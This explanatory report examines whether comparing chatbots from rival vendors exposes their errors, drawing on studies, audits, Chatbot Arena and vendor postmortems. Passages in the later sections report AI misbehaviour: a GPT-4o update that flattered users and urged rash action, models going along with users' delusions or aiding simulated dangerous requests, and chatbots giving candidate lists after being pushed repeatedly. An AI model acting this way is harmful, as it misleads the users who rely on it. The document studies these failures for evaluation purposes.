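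**Shared training text** is the most frequently proposed cause of these errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four rival models' beliefs about the history of writing with data on the subject. All four were biased in the same direction on the same features, which the paper attributes to the text they learned from. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) suggests a mechanism. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models often answered questions wrongly even when they could recall the relevant facts separately. The paper attributes this to the models following strong associations from training instead of the facts in the question. Models that learned from similar text could pick up the same misleading associations. This is plausible, but neither study trained models on different text to see whether the shared errors disappeared.

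*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that training on human preferences and similarities in design may also push models towards similar answers. In that study, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate how similar the models are, because even ideal forecasters would have correlated errors when the same events surprised them. If two forecasters independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7.

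**Training on rivals' outputs** could pass one company's mistakes to another, but the evidence is thin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public connection between the two. An undisclosed link seems likely, but it could be a licence or a common base model rather than training on outputs. Researchers would need training records to test this cause properly, and vendors rarely publish them.

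**Shared search sources** caused the false agreement over the BBC journalist's invented blog post. That case shows that this can happen, but not how often. The leaderboards and panels above don't measure its frequency, because they tested models without web search. Search could also reduce shared errors. It corrected ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, which an old model from any vendor would have got wrong.

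The clearest evidence, at least in tests, is for shared errors caused by **ambiguous or faulty questions**. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. It is therefore worth checking the key first when nearly every model's answer differs from it.

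Users' questions can be unclear too. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open models on factual questions after removing the detail that showed what each question was about. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. The guesses were less accurate, but nothing in their wording showed this. If two chatbots assume the most common meaning, they could agree on an answer to a question the user did not ask. The study does not report how often the guesses matched.

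Some shared errors come from the multiple-choice format itself. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in 24 models' errors that their overall skill did not explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, two OpenAI models chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. People who type questions into a chatbot do not give it lettered options, so this cause should not affect the answers they get.

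The useful response to a shared error depends on its cause. A user can check whether two products cite the same page and can reword an unclear question, but neither step helps if both models learned the same misconception in training.

### How many errors a second model still exposes

Shared errors are common, but the overlap is partial. The studies that document them also show that comparison with a second model often reveals the first one's errors. The table gives the share of errors revealed this way, calculated from the published figures where the papers do not report it.

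| Comparison | Possible answers | Exposed share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two average models on the Hugging Face leaderboard (Kim and colleagues) | Mostly ten | About 70% |
| Two average models on Helm (Kim and colleagues) | Four | About 66% |
| Two more accurate models on Helm (Kim and colleagues) | Four | About 55% |
| Average pair of judges (Kohli) | Three | At least 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Kohli) | Three | At least 26% |
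| Pairs of probes, errors of the better one (Gorbett and colleagues) | Two | 39–43% |

The share is generally higher when there are more possible answers, as the theory predicts, although the models and tasks also differ between rows. Even in the row with the lowest share, a user who checked Claude's verdicts against Gemini's would have seen a conflict on a quarter of the errors. The items in that row were also unusually ambiguous.

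Larger groups of models expose more errors. The 37 models in Bradley's data all gave the same answer to only one of the 160 questions that they all got wrong. The majority verdict of Kohli's nine-model panel was wrong on 280 items, but at least one model dissented on 251 of them. Investigating every split would have offered a chance to find about 90% of the panel's errors, even though the nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

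The drawback is that disagreement raises many alarms. The panel split on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was right on 430 of those. A vendor might pay people to examine that many conflicts. An ordinary user who gets conflicting answers from two chatbots about compensation for a delayed flight has to decide whether the conflict is worth an hour of checking.

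## Surveys and experiments on people who compare chatbots

An ordinary user sees that two chatbots disagree only after asking both the same question. It is hard to tell from surveys how often people do this, because a person can use two chatbots without ever asking them the same thing. Caswell (2026), in *Reddit users aren’t picking one AI chatbot anymore*, describes enthusiasts who give ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini different jobs. Someone who writes code with Claude and plans meals with Gemini, for example, never sees how their answers to the same question differ.

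*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that, in a survey of British business leaders by the research company GWI, 81% used AI as an everyday tool and some used one AI to check another's facts. The survey also found that 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. The article describes the 26% who reported financial losses as "more than half", but the 26% figure is probably correct, because it appears between 35% for customer complaints and 24% for reputational damage in a list ordered from the most common consequence to the least.

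Other surveys asked how people react to conflicting information. MediaPost's *When AI Responses Clash With Brand Claims* (2026) reports that when a chatbot contradicts a brand's claims, consumers do not automatically believe either and do their own research. Brightmine's *AI mistrust costing businesses £29bn* covers research by the AI company UnlikelyAI. Of the office workers surveyed, 30% said they lost perspective after prompting AI tools repeatedly and getting inconsistent answers, and 31% felt unable to decide whether to trust AI or their own intuition.

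None of these figures measures the share of ordinary users who ask two products the same question. Even a small share would be enough to expose common errors, but rare ones are more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose 1% of the people who ask ChatGPT a question that it gets wrong also ask Gemini, which gets it right. If 10,000 people ask ChatGPT the question, about 100 will see the conflict. If only 20 do, there is an 82% chance that none of them will see it.

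### What people do with conflicting answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer and then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the subject and were not allowed to look anything up while doing so.

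Almost everyone followed the passages when they agreed or when there was only one. A dissenting passage made people more willing to keep their own answer. The table covers participants whose first answer differed from the one that all or most of their passages gave.

| What they read | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
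| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, one of them dissenting | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The dissenting passage helped some participants keep a right answer, but it stopped a similar share from correcting a wrong one. Participants followed the AI less but got no better at telling when to follow it. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

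Conflict did seem to make people read more carefully. Lee and colleagues found that people who read conflicting passages scored higher on the questions, after adjusting for how many passages were right and for other factors. The benefit was clear with two passages, but there was no significant effect with three. The researchers suggest that conflict helps when it is challenging but manageable. Another possible reason is that three passages always produce a majority, which saves the reader from having to think. One participant was confident in a wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

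The experiment attributed all the passages to one assistant, and people who saw the assistant contradict itself rated its ability lower. Someone comparing ChatGPT with Gemini might instead keep trusting one and blame the other. Testing this would require an experiment with named rivals.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested advice from panels of three and five AIs, also found that disagreement reduces reliance more easily than it improves decisions. Participants followed the majority less often when even one AI dissented. With panels of three, disagreement helped people keep initially correct answers, but overall it did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) likewise found that people relied less on inconsistent answers than on consistent ones. Watching a video that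 presented language models as machines may have further reduced their reliance on inconsistent answers.

People may also ignore a conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants could see separate AI assessments based on different kinds of data. They followed the AI's advice more often when the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement had no effect on their decisions, even though conflicts helped indicate when the AI was wrong. This is possibly because the display showed the disagreement without explaining what it meant. The paper also cites an experiment in which showing which model gave which answer, in addition to a simple warning that the models disagreed, could increase over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong). Listing brand names beside conflicting answers might therefore do more harm than good.

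### The cost of choosing the wrong side

Systems A and B from the earlier example show how much a user can lose by adjudicating badly. They err on 8% and 6% of yes/no questions, with an error correlation of 0.3. They disagree on 9.2% of questions and are both wrong on another 2.4%. If a user picks the right answer in a share q of the conflicts, the share of questions on which the user ends up wrong is:

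Final error rate = 2.4% + 9.2% × (1 − q)

A user who tosses a coin to settle every conflict is wrong on 7% of questions. That is slightly better than relying on A alone but worse than relying on B alone. Someone who normally uses B benefits from also consulting A only if they pick the right answer in more than 61% of conflicts. For someone who normally uses A, the threshold is only 39%, because B is usually right when the two disagree.

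The participants in *One vs. Many* had no reliable way to reach such thresholds. Some chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, and others chose the one that fitted what they already believed. Fluency is a poor guide because chatbots write fluently even when they are wrong. Prior belief is also a poor guide when it caused the mistake. For example, a saver who thinks the Isa allowance is £25,000 would tend to side with ChatGPT against Gemini. Participants were also less likely to name the right country when the wrong passage came first. People who ask their usual chatbot first might favour its answer for the same reason.

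Believing the wrong chatbot harms the user more than the vendor. The user has still seen that the chatbots gave different answers and can report this without knowing which one failed. The vendor loses that information only if the user picks an answer and tells nobody.

### Opening the source

A user can check a chatbot's answer by opening the pages it cites instead of asking a second chatbot, but many don't. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier research in which people sought outside confirmation less often when using AI and tended to agree with its answers, right or wrong. People who doubt an answer don't always check it, and those who check may still follow a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) therefore treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate things to measure.

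*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of sources in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions using replies from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that half were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The first two columns of figures below show how often participants answered correctly. The last column estimates their accuracy if Theta were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way.

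| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Estimate with Theta 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 75% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Showing sources alone worked best when Theta was wrong. By these figures, though, once an AI is right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation would give users more right answers overall, while making them less likely to notice the AI's failures. The low scores in the "wrong" column are partly due to the choice of questions, since fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly.

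Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. People still accepted these three wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

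Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right only 37% of the time, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. People who had links but ignored them were right 24% of the time. Those who opened links also took about twice as long over each question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Opening a source probably helped, but people who do so may also be more careful in general.

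People may check sources even less outside a laboratory. In an earlier study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for the researchers. The rate of opening sources was 64% in that study and 26% in the larger online experiment, possibly because being watched made people more diligent.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to testing a source against a second AI's opinion. Participants judged AI-generated answers about documents using one of three aids: the full document, passages a search tool had picked out, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People judged about as well with the passages as with the full document, and they worked faster. The explanation also made them fast, but they trusted it too much and became less accurate. Long answers could make this problem worse.

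A second chatbot is more useful for raising doubts about an answer than for settling them. Someone who has read one fluent answer about tax may see no reason to open its sources, but a conflicting answer from another chatbot gives them a reason to check. They can then resolve the conflict by reading the tax authority's own page.

### Voting on answers side by side

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where the public compares chatbots on a very large scale. A visitor types a question and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for one answer, marks them as tied, or marks both as bad. The site then reveals which models wrote them. Hiding the names until then keeps a model's brand from influencing the vote.

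The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. If models i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the predicted chance that a voter prefers i is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

The site's software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Ignoring ties, two models with equal ratings should each win half of their contests, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%. A model that wins 60% of its contests against another should be about 70 points ahead.

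A rating calculated from votes does not account for which answer is right. A model may win 60% of votes because it is more accurate, or because voters like its tone and layout. If two models disagree about flight compensation and the voter prefers the one that is confidently wrong, that model's rating rises. Even when voters choose correctly, the rating combines all their choices into one number, so a vendor cannot use it to find which questions its model got wrong. A vote that both answers are bad is closer to an error report, but it doesn't identify the error.

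Vendors can also choose which model to enter. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, tuned for conversation, reached second place, but the public version later ranked far lower. That month Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argues that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%.

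Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models' scores each had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that the site published scores only for models that vendors released. If the site rates the chosen model on new votes, most of that 20-point error should disappear. But a vendor that tests many variants can still pick the one that voters like best. The two sides agree that private testing took place but dispute how much it distorted the ranking. Whichever side is right, the ratings do not measure factual errors.

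The conversations behind the votes could reveal more failures than the ratings do. They contain real users' questions and two models' answers to each. A vendor with access to them could search for factual conflicts between the answers and check them against outside evidence, whichever answer the voter preferred.

### Products that ask several models at once

Some products save users from having to ask each chatbot separately. Perplexity's Model Council sends a question to several companies' models, and another model combines their answers and points out where they differ. The programmer Andrej Karpathy published a similar tool, LLM Council, in November 2025. In his tool, several models answer the question and rank one another's answers without seeing which model wrote each one, and then a "chairman" model writes the final reply.

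A combined answer is convenient, but the model that writes it has to choose between conflicting claims, and unless it looks up evidence it may make the same mistake as the models it is judging. If it resolves a conflict without telling the user, the user loses the warning that comparison was meant to provide. The experiments above suggest that displaying the conflict is not enough either. A better design might state the conflicting claims plainly ("one answer gives the allowance as £20,000 and another as £25,000") and link to a page that could settle the question.

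These products could also help find failures because the company running them receives several models' answers to the same question, unlike the vendor of a single chatbot. It could detect conflicts that its users overlook and report them to the vendors concerned, if its privacy rules allowed it.

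## Audits that put the same questions to several products

An auditor prepares a fixed list of questions with known answers, puts the whole list to every product and records the date of each reply. The known answers let the auditor catch even the errors that every product makes, whereas a user who compares two chatbots learns only whether their answers conflict. Counting all the answers, right and wrong, also lets the auditor calculate an error rate. The 39 major errors in Full Fact's earlier trial, for example, would be alarming in 100 answers but much less so in 10,000. The dates matter because the facts or the product can change between two replies.

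### Six models and the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial models for 14 days in February 2026, with web search switched on. Each day they collected new articles from six BBC services, each in a different language. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six models, used the articles to write 25 five-option questions per service. All six models answered the same questions on the same day. Of the 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions, 1,497 (12%) were wrong.

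| Share of answers wrong | All languages | English | Hindi | English, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | 3.4% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 14.0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.3% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 4.3% | 18.0% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 15.0% | 11.4% | 24.6% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | 25.7% | 45.4% | Not tested |

Every model did worst in Hindi, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Even without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often returned English pages with different details. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 chose 10%, a figure common in English sources, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. Part of the gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service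 carries more local news, which was difficult for the models in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from American servers, which may have favoured English results.

For the last column, the researchers changed one fact in each of 100 questions. One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. It was his father who had died, but GPT-5 answered without pointing this out.

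These error rates are probably lower than in ordinary use, as on other multiple-choice tests. When the researchers repeated one day's test without answer options, the error rate rose from 13% to about 29%. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the audit, so the GPT-5 row may overstate how often ChatGPT was wrong at the time.

### Why the answers were wrong

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories by majority vote.

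| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found no relevant source, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Gave an answer in an unusable or inconsistent form | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
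| Confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The first two rows make up 71.5% of the errors, so a vendor would probably gain more from improving search than from improving the model's reasoning. The exact shares are uncertain because all three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, and for 141 errors each gave a different cause.

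Some of the errors would not have misled a chatbot user. GPT-5 once named the right Indian government department in its explanation but selected the letter for another. In other cases the answer key is open to dispute. The BBC wrote that the TV series *Dawson's Creek* had averaged "about six million" viewers. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season and chose five million, which was marked wrong. Two chatbots relying on Wikipedia would have agreed with each other, and both would have been marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their literal scoring can penalise answers that are materially correct.

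### Errors the six models had in common

Suzgun and colleagues report that models from all four vendors gave similar wrong answers to Hindi questions, but they don't say how many errors the models shared. In each language, the questions missed by all six models can number at most as many as the best model missed. Across all the languages, that limit adds up to about 88 of the 2,100 questions, or 4.2%. Up to 35 of those 88 would be in Hindi, although only a sixth of the test questions were.

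The limits for pairs depend on how far apart the two models are in accuracy. Even if GPT-5 missed every question that Gemini 3 Flash missed, Gemini was right on at least 71% of GPT-5's errors. In Hindi, that minimum falls to 59%. So a person who relied on GPT-5 and also consulted Gemini would have seen a conflict on most of GPT-5's mistakes. A person who relied on Gemini and consulted GPT-5 has no such guarantee, because GPT-5 may have missed all the same questions. The minimum is much lower for two models of similar accuracy. For Gemini 3 Flash on Grok 4's errors, it is only 12%. The researchers have published all the answers, so anyone could replace these limits with exact counts.

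GPT-5 was wrong on 81% of the questions with false premises and Claude on 54%, so both must have been wrong on at least 35%, though not always with the same answer. This fits the case of Allan Brooks, who got encouragement from both ChatGPT and Gemini when he asked leading questions.

The models used different sources, which should make their errors less alike. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude and GPT-5 almost never did, possibly because their vendors respect the BBC's restrictions on automated copying. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia most often, but it supplied only 3.1% of the citations, so one shared website is unlikely to explain most of the Hindi errors.

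### The same question on another day

Most audits ask each product a question only once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff compared the replies to 22 questions with benchmark answers they had written. Many replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But in a handful of cases a chatbot's answer changed materially over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

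This instability can look like a difference between products. Suppose two chatbots each answer a yes/no question correctly on 80% of days, and their bad days are unrelated. Two answers will conflict 32% of the time, whether they come from both chatbots on the same day or from one chatbot on two different days. An auditor who asked each chatbot once might conclude that one was better on this question, when they were equally unreliable.

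Asking each product the same question several times can show whether answers differ more between products than within one product. A conflict between products is useful even if it comes from one product's varying answers, since a chatbot that is wrong one day in five has a fault. But the vendor's first attempt to reproduce that fault would fail 80% of the time. Answers can also depend on who is asking, as Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, though the researchers studying this think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

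Full Fact also found errors that a comparison between chatbots could have missed. Several models gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

### Seven products and an American election

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The firm Dewey Digital took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October, it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

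Results varied more by product than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered equally often, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. A product with that rate could share at most about a fifth of Claude's errors, so a voter who got a wrong or outdated answer from Claude and also asked that product would usually have seen a different answer or a refusal. Refusals were common in Spanish, where 32% of voting questions got no usable answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

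Comparing chatbots' answers would have worked less well in the 2024 election. When testers put voters' questions to five chatbots that year, four made the same mistake, saying that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before election day, PBS reported.

Error rates from different audits are hard to compare. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, cites a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. That is more than twice the non-profit's figure, but a test that counts incomplete answers as failures will find more failures.

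### How the vendors replied

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the election findings for the broadcaster NPR. NPR also ran its own smaller test, asking five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, but four supplied lists after two or three prompts, which often included the claim that the user was in a hurry. A comparison of only the first replies would have missed this failure.

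Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' responses. Anthropic objected that the non-profit had tested partly through a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through that interface and on the web and found them similar. OpenAI objected to an experiment designed to draw out a particular response. This objection seems to refer to NPR's requests for recommendations, so it does not address the finding about voting rules. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Meta pointed to its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which offers Grok, did not reply.

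Anthropic's objection resembles one Meta made to the 2024 test. Meta told reporters that its Llama 2 model was meant for developers and that the public would not use it for election questions, according to the Las Vegas Sun. An auditor can prevent this dispute by testing the public product, or by publishing results for both the public product and the developer version on the same questions.

None of the replies shows whether the products became more accurate. Anthropic said that it had updated Claude's instructions on requests for voting advice, but that doesn't address wrong registration deadlines. Fixing errors quickly matters in an election because more people ask about voting just before the vote. Anthropic reported that elections and voting made up more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day (*Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026), compared with 0.51% in a sample week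 (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026).

### A thousand claims without an answer key

Some studies have fixed questions, dates and a denominator but no known answers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave five models 1,000 claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking product. Each model had to label every claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, without explaining its choice. Jordanov is Lenz's chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary AI models are unreliable.

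The models disagreed on 672 claims. If each claim has exactly one right label, as *Beyond Benchmarks* assumes, at least 672 of the 5,000 verdicts (13.4%) were wrong. The theory also allows counting every verdict outside the largest group of matching verdicts on each claim, which raises the minimum to 1,252 (25%).

The assumption is weak because some claims fit both True and Mostly True. The models' labels were only one step apart on 329 of the 672 claims. Even True and Misleading can both fit a claim that is literally accurate but leaves out something important. The clearest conflicts are the 211 claims that one model labelled True and another False.

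In August, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) published a second round with newer models and new claims. This time every model could search the web and had to give its reasoning, and the prompt defined five labels: True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False. The table shows the minimum number of verdicts that must be wrong in each round, depending on which conflicts count.

| Conflicts that count as errors | May, of 5,000 verdicts | August, of 4,985 verdicts |
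|---|---|---|
| Any difference, counting every verdict outside the largest group | 1,252 (25.0%) | 1,130 (22.7%) |
| Any difference, counting one error per claim | 672 (13.4%) | 632 (12.7%) |
| Labels at least two steps apart | 343 (6.9%) | 232 (4.7%) |
| True against False | 211 (4.2%) | 34 (0.7%) |

The total number of conflicts hardly changed, but direct contradictions almost disappeared. Part of the fall may come from the new Mostly False label, which gave models an alternative to False. Even with the 75 claims whose furthest labels were three steps apart, such as True and Mostly False, included, the count is only 109. Newer models, web search and clearer instructions may all have helped, but everything changed at once, so their effects can't be separated. The August version of *Beyond Benchmarks* also acknowledges that some claims may reasonably fit more than one label.

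The May panel had less variety than its size suggests, because it included Gemini 3 Pro twice, with and without web search. The two versions gave different labels on 25% of the claims. A person who asked the same model with search on and then off could easily have mistaken these differences for disagreement between rival products.

Jordanov plans to have people label the May claims, which would supply the missing answer key. An audit can also use claims that professionals have already judged. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, though the models may have seen the published ratings in training.

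### Whether companies fix what audits find

The best-known evidence that companies respond to public comparisons comes from tests of face analysis software, several years before the chatbot audits. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

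In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same three companies and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit | All faces, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
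| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had higher error rates in the second audit than any of the named companies. This suggests that naming companies publicly prompted them to fix their software, but it doesn't prove it. Amazon and Kairos may also have improved, since there were no earlier results to compare theirs with. The named companies could also have tuned their software to the audit's photographs, in which case the improvement on other faces would have been smaller.

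Testing several products together probably added to the pressure. Microsoft's lower error rate in the first audit was evidence that its rivals could do better. In the election test, five rival products made fewer mistakes than Anthropic's and Microsoft's on the same voting questions, which is evidence that those two companies could do better too.

Fixes to chatbots are harder to verify than fixes to face-analysis software. That software has one narrow task, so retesting it on similar photographs shows whether it has improved. A chatbot vendor may correct one answer without removing the underlying fault, so a follow-up audit would need to ask both the original questions and new ones of the same kind.

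### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers. The companies had agreed in advance to tell each other what they found, whereas Digital's compiler team had little reason to report the many bugs it found in rivals' products.

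When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on factual questions without web access, the models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. A user who asked both companies' models the same question would often have seen one decline and the other give a false answer, as with the questions about old lottery numbers.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. It also found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with o3 as the main exception, sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions. Anthropic's testers noticed those cases because they had decided beforehand what a bad reply would look like. They could have missed them if they had only compared the two companies' replies.

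The companies cautioned against treating the results as a ranking, partly because each knew its own models much better than its rival's. It is unclear how many fixes the exercise led to. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the tests but before the companies published the results, and reported that it was less prone to flattery and false answers. But the model must have been largely finished by the time of the tests, so the exercise can have contributed little to the improvement.

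## User reports, bug bounties and incident databases

Audits can find only the failures that their questions cover, whereas users report whatever goes wrong for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of how complaints led them to a fault. Both companies often compared versions of their own products, but none of these accounts mentions a comparison with a rival's.

### Faults that users noticed first

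On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. The standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' favourable reaction and released the update.

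By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company had compared the two versions in an A/B test before the release, but the test measured how much users liked them, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the flattery worse. Comparing the update with Claude might not have helped much either, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer and found flattery in both companies' models.

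Anthropic took weeks to find three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates, so some people complained while others saw nothing wrong.

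Much the same happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes that had passed internal tests. The first made the model think less by default. The second was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. The third added an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the reported problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug in the second change.

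The table shows how long each of these faults lasted.

| Fault | Effect | Introduced | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattery and encouragement of rash decisions | April 24, 2025 | About April 29 | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude's output corrupted | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
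| Compiler fault on Claude's chips | Likely words dropped from consideration | August 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | 9–17 |
| Claude Code thinks less by default | Less intelligent work | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code told to be brief | Lower coding quality | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

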